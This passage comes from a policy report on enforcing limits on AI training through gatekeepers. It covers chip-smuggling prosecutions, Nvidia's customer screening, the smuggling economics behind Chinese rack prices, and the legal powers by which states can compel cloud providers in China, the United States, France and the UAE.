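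Hsu's purchases show how little each supplier may see. The Wire China (2026) found court documents describing his $55.6 million order for 2,400 accelerators from the server builder Lenovo. A company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions.

Lenovo could see that a Houston company was ordering a very large number of chips, while Hsu's bank could see that somebody else had supplied the deposit. Either fact might have an innocent explanation, but a supplier that knew both would have had more reason to ask questions. This is the gap between gatekeepers that Tuch described. The Justice Department's announcement accuses neither Lenovo nor Nvidia of wrongdoing.

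### The Super Micro indictment

In a larger case, from March 2026, the defendants include people inside a gatekeeper, the server builder Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Sun was an outside broker.

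Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and that the group then sent many of them to China without a licence. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that total as the amount smuggled. The department says at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. It also alleges that "massive quantities" were diverted overall, but doesn't say how much of the other $2 billion that includes.

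The accused allegedly used false records and staged equipment to deceive Super Micro's compliance team, and the same equipment to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify the identity of the people who meet them and test whether the machines work.

None of this has been tested at trial, and Chang was still a fugitive when the indictment became public. Super Micro was not a defendant. It put its two employees on leave and dropped the contractor, according to Fox News. Its shares still fell by roughly 12 per cent in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2026), so a gatekeeper can suffer a large loss without owing a fine. Gerut (2026) notes in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that the company had been through an earlier export case involving Iran.

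If the allegations are true, a heavier fine on Super Micro might have prompted better inspections, but it would not have changed the incentives of insiders who were already deceiving the company. Personal penalties might change those incentives, and the most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud provider that grew out of an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. US authorities are investigating whether it helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips or use them remotely.

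Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company that month and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation.

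The two departments have announced no charges, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Singaporean police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The police warned her for understating her role at the company and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

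*NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the United States put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 25 November 2026. Suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled American goods to companies on this list. Listing is an administrative decision and requires much less proof than a conviction.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a customer can therefore lose its supply without official notice. The joint statement does not explain Nvidia's decision, but the timing suggests the request for records prompted it. A government may be able to influence a gatekeeper just by asking about a customer, although in this case the request came after Megaspeed had bought a great many chips.

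### What Nvidia did under pressure

Nvidia has since taken broader measures, most of them known only through the Financial Times.

| Date | Reported measure | What came before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Stopped sales to Megaspeed | Investigators asked for sales records | Joint statement by two US departments |
| By July 2026 | More than halved its list of approved Asian buyers | Pressure from Washington and new guidance | Three unnamed people |
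| By November 2026 | Told clouds to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers | Growing concern about Chinese rentals | Five unnamed people |
| November 2026 | Stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | New BIS rule on remote access | Three unnamed people |

Nvidia halved its list of Asian buyers after tougher reviews in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and its staff now visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, according to Nair in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. More than half of the previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review, though they can reapply. Reuters could not verify the FT's report.

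This is close to the know-your-customer duty that Egan and Heim proposed, except that a chip vendor imposes it. It suggests such checks are practical on a large scale. But failing the review does not prove that a customer diverted chips, and nobody has published how many of the removed firms were honest.

The 51 per cent condition is less certain. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Sales staff reportedly passed it on orally, and it covers only new contracts. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites a report by The Information that the condition is non-binding guidance. An oral condition is hard for a regulator to audit, and a vendor can enforce it more strictly for some customers than for others.

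A cap on the share of a cloud's business that comes from Chinese customers would do little to limit training, even if Nvidia enforced it. A cloud with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the cloud doubled in size, it could rent them twice as many. The cap mainly pushes clouds to find other customers, and a Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that this was difficult outside the United States.

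Nvidia halted chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report carried by CNA, says that server builders told buyers Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although this included some sales in Taiwan and China.

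A company that interrupts business on that scale evidently takes the rule seriously, but it may simply be obeying the rule rather than screening carefully, because most advanced chips bound for those countries now need a licence. Other gatekeepers were also affected. Some bankers stopped providing about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. As the deadline approached, a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

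### The price of a rack in China

Smuggled chips are expensive. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 accelerators sold in China for 18.5 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, while the same rack costs about $600,000 on the international market. 오 calculates in *엔비디아, 데이터센터 협력사에 "中 고객 의존도 49% 밑으로 낮춰라* that the Chinese price was about 4.7 times as high. The figures come from the Financial Times, whose source for the Chinese sale was one person familiar with the deals, so they may not represent the whole market.

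A gap this large is evidence that the controls restrict supply. If anyone could move racks into China easily, competing sellers would drive the price down towards $600,000 plus shipping and tax. Buyers pay much more because they can't get enough chips legally.

The same gap rewards anyone who can get chips through. If smugglers lose a fraction *q* of their racks to seizure, and we ignore their other costs, they break even when

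$$(1-q) \times \$2.8\text{ million} = \$0.6\text{ million}$$

which gives a *q* of about 79 per cent. A smuggler could buy ten racks for $6 million, lose seven and sell the remaining three for $8.4 million. Transport, middlemen and the risk of prison all reduce the profit, but seizing goods would have to be very common to make smuggling unprofitable by itself.

Smugglers can also use the margin to bribe insiders. A smuggler could pay an employee of a server builder $200,000 per rack and still have $2 million left for other costs and profit. For fifty racks, the employee would receive $10 million, compared with the $36,000 commission that tempted the saleswoman in the earlier example. Better checks could raise the reward for smuggling by reducing supply. If the Chinese price rose to $3.5 million as a result, smugglers could lose 83 per cent of their racks and still break even.

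The number of chips that get through can't be inferred from the price, because strong demand can keep it high even when smugglers deliver many. According to 오, the Financial Times reported that smuggled supply had fallen and that Chinese companies were relying more on foreign clouds. If so, checks on sales have shifted some demand from buying chips to renting them.

### How much gets through

BIS has limited resources to detect violations, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its technology as outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million it had in 2025. Even the requested budget is less than the value of the servers that Super Micro's insiders allegedly diverted in a few weeks. In 2025, BIS reportedly had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

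One way to estimate smuggling is to add up the known cases. Hsu's Lenovo order works out at about $23,000 per accelerator, so his $160 million would have bought about 6,900. If the servers in the Super Micro case cost between $40,000 and $75,000 per accelerator, $510 million worth would have contained between 6,800 and 12,750. Together, the two cases come to roughly 14,000 to 20,000 accelerators. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case had gone to China, the combined total would be between 40,000 and 69,000.

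These figures are rough and cover only two cases, one of them unproven. Hsu's total includes chips that he only tried to export, and neither figure counts smugglers the authorities missed. In 2025, Grunewald and Tim Fist made a wider estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From public reports of smuggling and assumptions about what those reports missed, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

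Even the bottom of that range would supply ten clusters like the one the invented company rented. Neither method can show whether gatekeepers stopped most attempts. The true volume of diverted chips is twice what investigators found if they find half of them, and twenty times as much if they find one in twenty.

Counting prosecutions has the same problem. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the authorities had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. Twice as many cases next year could mean smuggling had doubled or BIS had hired more investigators. Cases also come disproportionately from places where investigators can get records and make arrests. An exposed monitoring tool, rather than a supplier's check, linked 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned China Telecom, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Prosecution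 records also omit smugglers whom careful distributors turned away.

Random checks would produce a better estimate. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking randomly chosen buyers to return particular chips at short notice, which they rate as highly effective. If BIS asked for 500 chips and buyers couldn't produce 25, it could estimate that about 5 per cent of the chips sold were missing, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Some of the missing chips might be lost or broken, but the estimate wouldn't depend on where investigators already suspected smuggling.

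### Liability, insiders and political attention

Nvidia's behaviour is the best evidence that gatekeepers respond to the threat of liability. It cut off Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, reportedly reviewed its Asian customers under pressure from Washington, and reportedly stopped shipments within days of a stricter rule. But fear of a fine is only one possible reason, since Nvidia also had to consider its reputation, its relations with the government and the risk that Congress would pass a harsher law. Its behaviour is therefore stronger evidence that gatekeepers respond to government pressure in general than that they respond to fines.

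The Megaspeed case also suggests that pressure works best when it is specific. A knowledge standard had covered Nvidia's sales for years, yet the company apparently kept selling to Megaspeed until an official asked about that customer by name. A regulator enforcing an AI agreement could regularly ask each cloud provider about a few of its largest customers, including some chosen at random so that the question didn't reveal a suspicion.

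The Super Micro indictment raises a serious objection to relying on companies alone. Even at a firm that intends to comply, a senior salesman may put the sale first, and the compliance team then has to check information that a colleague may have invented. Still, the allegations concern one company, and Hsu bought chips without any known accomplice at Lenovo. Smugglers may not need an insider if a company's checks are weak. Rewards for employees who report their colleagues, and outside auditors who choose their own samples, would address the insider problem more directly than a larger corporate fine.

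Political attention is harder to separate from either explanation. According to Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*, the Commerce Department published its remote-access rule days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and the department added Megaspeed to the Entity List two days later. The scandal may have sped up these decisions, but it can't explain the whole inquiry, which began in 2024, and agencies normally need months to write a long rule.

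The government's commitment to the controls has been uneven. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken restrictions on AI chip sales to China. But his department claims to have raised penalties in export cases eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

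On the day that prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling the same model two months earlier. The dispute over Trump's decision overshadowed the prosecutions, according to The Wire China. A supplier that turns away a profitable customer risks its government later deciding that the sale is acceptable and a competitor making it instead. Cloud providers would take the same risk under an AI agreement if they turned away customers to enforce its limit on training.

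## Cloud providers that a state can compel

A government that wants a forbidden training run to succeed can order firms to supply it, as well as stop fining them for doing so. A state-compellable provider is one that its host state (the state in whose territory or under whose law it operates) can force to serve a customer, stay silent or withhold records. The state may use a court order or informal pressure, such as a minister's remark that the provider's licence is due for renewal.

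In one version of the hypothetical case, the dozen employees are secretly working for the host state's defence ministry. On day ten, when the cloud provider is about to cut them off, an official calls and asks it to leave the cluster running. Whether the provider can refuse depends on its ties to the state.

### Five ties between a provider and a state

A state that owns a cloud provider can replace its manager with someone more willing to comply, but it may choose not to. The Norwegian state, for example, holds about 54 per cent of the telecoms company Telenor but leaves commercial decisions to the board.

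A state can also control managers without owning the company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. In China, the Communist Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies, so these companies are under both state ownership and political control.

A law can require a private company to assist the state even if the company has no political connections, but the manager can argue about what the law requires. A company that depends on the state for licences or contracts faces vaguer pressure. ByteDance and Alibaba, for example, are not state-owned, but they need the state's goodwill to operate. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including these two to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia processor, according to a Financial Times report cited in TelecomTV's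 *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*.

Finally, a provider may have no tie to the state except a data centre in its territory. Police can still enter the building, cut the power or detain the staff, and the provider cannot quickly move the data centre elsewhere.

An AI agreement that treated only state-owned clouds as untrustworthy would therefore miss most of the ways a government can pressure a provider. Even if the state sold its shares, the other four ties would remain.

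### Forced service, silence and withheld records

If the official orders the provider to keep serving the customer, the provider can no longer refuse, but it could still tell other governments about the run.

An order to stay silent has the opposite effect, because the provider may turn the company away but can't warn anyone. In the earlier example of ten providers, a ban on reporting refusals would raise a violator's chance of success from about 25 per cent back to 65 per cent.

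An order to withhold records prevents a later audit. In the earlier example, the auditor needed the provider's usage records to find the 7 million missing chip-hours. Inspectors could still check the electricity bill if another company supplied the power and was free to share the bill.

### China's powers

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies may require any organization to give them necessary help, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal website. The law therefore supports forcing a cloud provider to help and stay silent, but only for intelligence work. That would plausibly include training a model for a spy agency but would exclude training one for a carmaker.

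Lawyers disagree about how much that limit matters. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave US regulators an opinion from a Chinese law firm, which argued that Chinese law doesn't authorize the government to make manufacturers spy through their products. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little when a company has no realistic way to resist the state in court. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as codifying existing practice. If so, repealing Article 7 would change little. It is hard to measure how often the state uses Article 7 because companies must keep the requests secret.

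The power to withhold records is easier to document. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $750,000), which a large cloud provider could easily pay, but in serious cases the provider could also lose its licence.

The article doesn't define "law enforcement body", so it is unclear whether the term covers a foreign regulator or an international inspector. But the article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties, so an AI agreement that China joined could settle the question in advance.

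Chinese authorities had already used older secrecy rules this way against another group of gatekeepers, audit firms. For years, the Chinese affiliates of the four largest firms refused to give the SEC their working papers on Chinese companies listed in the United States, saying Chinese law forbade it. Each paid $500,000 to settle the resulting case in 2015. American inspectors gained full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from US stock exchanges.

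### American powers to force service

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government its clearest power to force a company to supply goods or services. It lets agencies place "rated" orders, which a supplier must normally accept and fill before its other orders. If the Pentagon placed such an order with a cloud provider for a thousand accelerators, the provider might have to take them away from another customer.

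Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In the 1960s the government used it to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report large training runs, which is a demand for information rather than service.

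The act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes, so the government can use the act to have its orders filled first but not to confiscate the data centre. A supplier may also reject a rated order for something it doesn't sell. A cloud provider that rents out accelerators every day could hardly use that exception, but a developer might if an agency demanded a kind of model the developer had never offered. The cloud provider could argue that its usual terms of sale forbid unlicensed training, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

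Section 707 of the Defense Production Act could weaken gatekeeper liability because it protects companies from damages or penalties for actions that result from obeying an order under the act. A provider could cite it against a fine under the American law that implemented an AI agreement, unless Congress had written that law to prevent this. Section 707 doesn't entitle companies to repayment for their losses, however. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1996, when Agent Orange manufacturers asked the government to reimburse the money they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

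Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and it is unclear whether Congress has renewed it. Section 707 doesn't expire. The provisions that do expire also lapsed in October and November 2025, when the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they could arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

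### American secrecy and surveillance law

American courts can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a demand for a customer's data. In 2016 Microsoft said it had received nearly 2,600 such orders in eighteen months, more than two-thirds with no end date. The next year, the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most of these orders to one year. The orders conceal investigations of customers. When the government is the customer, the rules on classified information require the provider to stay silent instead.

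The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose and sets out how American authorities can compel disclosure, as Lawfare explains. It generally stops an American cloud provider from giving a foreign government the contents of a customer's files unless that government has an agreement with the United States. It doesn't stop the provider from sharing other records, such as how many chips the customer rented. An international inspector who needed only records of chip-hours could therefore get them more easily under this act than under China's Data Security Law, as long as the records weren't classified.

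Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to make providers help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 offers the best public evidence of what happens when an American provider refuses to comply, although the government can't use it to make a provider train a model.

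Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says existing orders to providers remain valid until they expire, and a special surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying one. The court approved the current programme on 17 March 2026, so those orders can last until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

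Some telecoms carriers had warned before the lapse that they might stop collecting data for fear of lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Yahoo tried this in 2008, when an earlier version of the law had expired, and the court ruled that the order to Yahoo was still valid. The government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Over four weeks that comes to

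$$7 \times \$250{,}000 \times (1+2+4+8) = \$26.25\text{ million}$$

The provider in the earlier example expected to lose $30 million if it served a violator. If it refused to comply and was fined on Yahoo's scale, its fines would pass $30 million on day 29, about when the invented company's run would end. Real contempt fines vary, but a court can raise them until the provider complies.

Providers sometimes win in court. In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed with an unnamed company that it wasn't the kind of provider the law covered, according to the heavily redacted *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023). The Brennan Center says the New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned data centres for cloud computing. Congress responded to the ruling in 2024 by extending the law to any service provider with access to equipment that people use to transmit or store communications.

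The Brennan Center argues that this new definition covers almost every American business, since nearly all of them have a wifi router, but the Senate Intelligence Committee called it a "technical modification" in an explanatory statement reprinted in the Congressional Record. The Record reported that the committee later voted unanimously to narrow the definition. A bill to do so was still pending in 2026.

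This dispute matters little to ordinary cloud providers, because the older definition already included companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, as a chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird explains. The change matters more to data-centre operators that house other companies' machines.

### France and the United Arab Emirates

A 1968 French law forbids anyone to give foreign authorities commercial or technical documents as evidence, except through treaty channels. Individuals who break it face up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. The US Supreme Court decided in 1987 that the law didn't stop American courts from demanding documents. French courts have seldom applied it, and the best-known conviction, in 2007, ended in a €10,000 fine. The law's defenders say it steers foreign requests into official channels, while critics say it mainly gives companies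 an excuse to withhold evidence. The treaty exception matters for treaty inspectors because France could agree in advance to let them see a provider's records.

The UAE has shown that a government can win concessions from a company by threatening its access to the market. In August 2010 the UAE's telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services from 11 October. BlackBerry sent encrypted data to servers abroad, where Emirati authorities couldn't monitor it. Three days before the deadline, the regulator cancelled the ban and said the services now complied with its rules. The terms of the settlement remained private, so outsiders couldn't tell how much access the authorities had gained.

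### Four hard cases

The table covers training runs that break an AI agreement but have the support of the provider's host state. "Punish" includes cutting off supplies or market access as well as imposing fines.

| Provider | Who can compel it | Who can punish it | Who would learn of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler's classified service | The United States | The United States, and other states where the company does business | Cleared staff, some officials and members of Congress |
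| Chinese state-owned telecom cloud | China | China, and the United States through supplies | Managers and Chinese officials, and outsiders mostly by accident |
| American cloud's site in the Gulf | The Gulf state and the United States | Both | Local staff, and probably the American head office |
| Chinese-owned cloud in Malaysia | Malaysia, and China through the parent company | Malaysia and China, and the United States through supplies | The parent company, and perhaps the landlord and chip suppliers |

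Amazon opened a cloud region for secret government data in 2017, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. At a classified site, the provider's compliance officer may lack the security clearance needed to ask what a customer is doing. Employees who disclosed a training run there could go to prison. Congressional committees might hear of it, but they too would have to keep it secret. A leak revealed American technology companies' part in the PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, six years after the programme began, whereas a training run could be over in a month.

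The discovery of 32 restricted B300 chips linked to China Telecom is a real example of how outsiders find out in the Chinese case. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that the Israeli security firm Lava reported the chips in October 2026 after finding them through Nvidia's own server-monitoring software. The software was open to the internet without a password, according to *Запрещенные ускорители Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 обнаружили в сети китайского государственного оператора* (2026).

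Lava couldn't establish where the chips were or how they got there. Their presence in China Telecom's network doesn't prove that they were in China, and the finding doesn't show who was using them. The number is also small, since 32 B300s equal about 109 H100s by BIS's measure of processing performance and would take roughly nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia didn't deny the finding but called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one per cent. That percentage leaves out chips that nobody has noticed, and a password would have been enough to hide these 32.

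Public documents can also reveal a state-linked site. In July 2025 Bloomberg found investment documents and tenders for 39 planned Chinese data centres that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. One state-owned site in Xinjiang accounted for about 70 per cent of the planned capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The documents don't prove that anyone obtained the chips.

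The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports stronger evidence from Shanghai, where a leasing company owned by a local government agency lent 90 million yuan to a firm whose loan documents described a server with restricted Nvidia chips. The lender was well placed to ask where the server came from, but American export controls don't bind it under Chinese law. It might behave differently under an agreement that China had joined and wanted to enforce.

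In the Gulf case, two governments have power over the same provider. The host government can threaten the provider's licence, electricity or local staff. The United States can give orders to the head office, and a 2018 law already makes American providers hand over data they control abroad. If the host orders the run to continue and the United States orders it to stop, the head office can probably disable the cloud software remotely. The host could then seize the chips, but it would need its own engineers to restart the cluster. If both governments want the run to go ahead, the provider has nobody to appeal to.

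A Chinese-owned cloud in Malaysia is harder to classify. Malaysian police can enter the building, but engineers at the parent company in China may control the machines, so local staff might not know what is running on them. China can pressure the parent, although lawyers disagree about how far its intelligence law reaches abroad. Article 36 covers data stored in China, so it wouldn't protect usage records kept only in Malaysia. The parent could bring those records under Article 36 by storing them in China.

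The United States can't order such a provider to disclose its records, but it can restrict the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* notes that the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies according to where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore remains restricted even if the machines are moved to Malaysia.

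### How compellable a provider is

A Chinese state-owned company has much less chance of refusing its government than an American company, which can challenge a surveillance order before independent judges. At least one American company has won such a challenge, but its victory lasted only until Congress changed the law. Judges may also never hear about a classified run that a provider hosts willingly.

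A provider can also resist by leaving the country. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results in mainland China. A hyperscaler with data centres in thirty countries could afford to leave one of them, but a small cloud with a single building doesn't have that option, however good its country's courts are.

States, including democracies, can therefore compel cloud providers to varying degrees. The degree can also vary between one company's sites. Amazon might be free to refuse the invented company at an ordinary data centre in Ireland, under heavy pressure to serve it in the Gulf, and unable even to discuss it at a classified site in the United States. An AI agreement would do better to assess each site separately than to approve or distrust whole companies, because a provider's checks are of little use at a site where the host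 state wants the violation.

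## When the host state is the violator

Suppose again that the invented company's employees are secretly working for the host state's defence ministry, and that the cloud provider has worked out what they are training. The provider must now refuse, report or do nothing, while operating under a government that wants the training run to finish.

### Four premises

A gatekeeper can be relied on to refuse and report a violator only if four things are true.

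1. It fears the penalty for serving the violator more than it values the client.
2. The authority that would punish it wants the violation stopped.
3. It may lawfully refuse the client and report it.
4. Its report reaches someone who will act.

A private developer can do little about any of these, but a host state can change all four.

A provider that weighs only money will refuse if

$$q \times L > V + R$$

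where *q* is the chance that the authorities trace the violation to it, *L* its liability, *V* its profit from the client, and *R* whatever it would lose by refusing. With an ordinary small client, *R* is close to zero. In the earlier example, the provider compared an expected loss of $30 million with a profit of $3 million and turned the customer away. If an official hints that refusing would cost it a licence worth $40 million a year, the right-hand side rises to $43 million and the provider serves the customer. The state can also reduce the left-hand side by promising not to prosecute.

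The official who would fine the provider usually answers to the same head of government as the defence ministry. The state may not even need to stop that official from acting. If the agreement lets each member license its own developers, the ministry can arrange a licence for the company, and the provider will find that the licence is genuine and have nothing to refuse or report. Other governments could detect this only if they could see every licence and question the reasons for it.

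The host state can use its legal powers to force a provider to supply service and stay silent about it. Even without such an order, the provider normally reports to its own national regulator, which can ignore the report. If a provider is willing to report to a foreign government, that government must believe the report and be able to act on it before the thirty days end.

These failures tend to occur together because a state that controls the regulator removes the domestic penalty and makes the domestic report useless.

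### American telephone companies after 2001

In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. The NSA needed access to the telephone companies' networks. The companies could refuse and had reason to, because federal law restricted what they could hand over and let customers sue them.

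In 2006 USA Today reported that the carrier Qwest had declined to supply call records for a related NSA programme without a court order, partly because its lawyers feared heavy fines. The NSA reportedly suggested that Qwest might lose future classified contracts if it refused. If the report is right, the threat of liability influenced a gatekeeper even when the client was the state. But the NSA had other carriers to turn to.

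The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme in December 2005, and customers began to sue carriers. *In re* (2011), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, covers 33 such suits. One of the laws involved sets a minimum award of $1,000 per person, so a carrier that had exposed 30 million customers could have owed $30 billion. In July 2006 the trial judge, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the leading suit, against AT&T, although the government argued that the case would reveal state secrets.

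Congress removed the threat of liability in July 2008. Section 802 of the amended Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required courts to dismiss a suit against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified one of five grounds. One ground covered carriers that had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that it was "determined to be lawful", even if that determination was wrong. Another was that the carrier had not assisted. If the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to review the evidence privately and could not reveal which ground applied, so a customer could lose without learning whether the carrier had done anything.

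Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certifications soon afterwards. The government's motion to dismiss relied only on section 802, according to Walker (2009) in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, and the certifications were enough for Walker to dismiss the suits. The Ninth Circuit held in December 2011 that section 802 was constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. A separate claim that the immunity had unconstitutionally taken the customers' property failed for lack of jurisdiction, according to FindLaw's *In re* (2011).

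The immunity did not cover the government. On the day it upheld section 802, the appeals court revived a suit alleging that the NSA had diverted internet traffic into secure rooms at AT&T sites. Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) noted that the Justice Department could still seek dismissal on state-secrets grounds. The department won dismissal on those grounds, and the suit ended in 2022 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

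The Senate Intelligence Committee's reasons for granting immunity matter more for an AI agreement than the outcome of any one suit. The committee worried that companies might refuse lawful requests in future if the suits went ahead. So it thought liability influenced gatekeepers, and it wanted to remove that influence.

The carriers' defenders fairly argue that companies should be able to trust a written assurance from the government during an emergency. But a cloud provider that receives such an assurance today knows that Congress gave the carriers immunity in 2008. It can reasonably expect the same protection if the assurance turns out to be wrong, which makes the penalty a weaker deterrent.

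### Chinese auditors and American inspectors

The Chinese dispute was about supervising gatekeepers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Congress created in 2002, must also inspect the foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but Chinese secrecy rules kept it from seeing the working papers of auditors in China. An audit firm in Shanghai risked an American fine if it withheld its papers and prosecution at home if it handed them over. The $500,000 settlements of 2015 were never likely to change which risk firms chose to take.

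In December 2020 Congress chose a better target for penalties when it enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. If the obstruction continues, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that use those firms, as a 2021 SEC notice explains. The ban directly penalizes the auditors' clients and indirectly penalizes a government that wants its companies to raise money in New York.

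The PCAOB ruled in December 2021 that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Three consecutive years of such findings would trigger the ban, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB confirms complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese auditing firms*. The United States and China reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors arrived in Hong Kong the next month. About 200 companies faced removal from US exchanges at the time, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

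The PCAOB tested the agreement before relying on it. It chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government, according to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site. Its staff saw complete working papers, kept what they needed and could take testimony from everyone involved in the audits. In December the board withdrew its earlier findings, and in a fact sheet it credited the leverage Congress had given it (PCAOB, 2022). Later that month, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

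Access has continued since then. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing while Washington was examining the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side promised not to lower its standards and that cooperation still depends on complete access.

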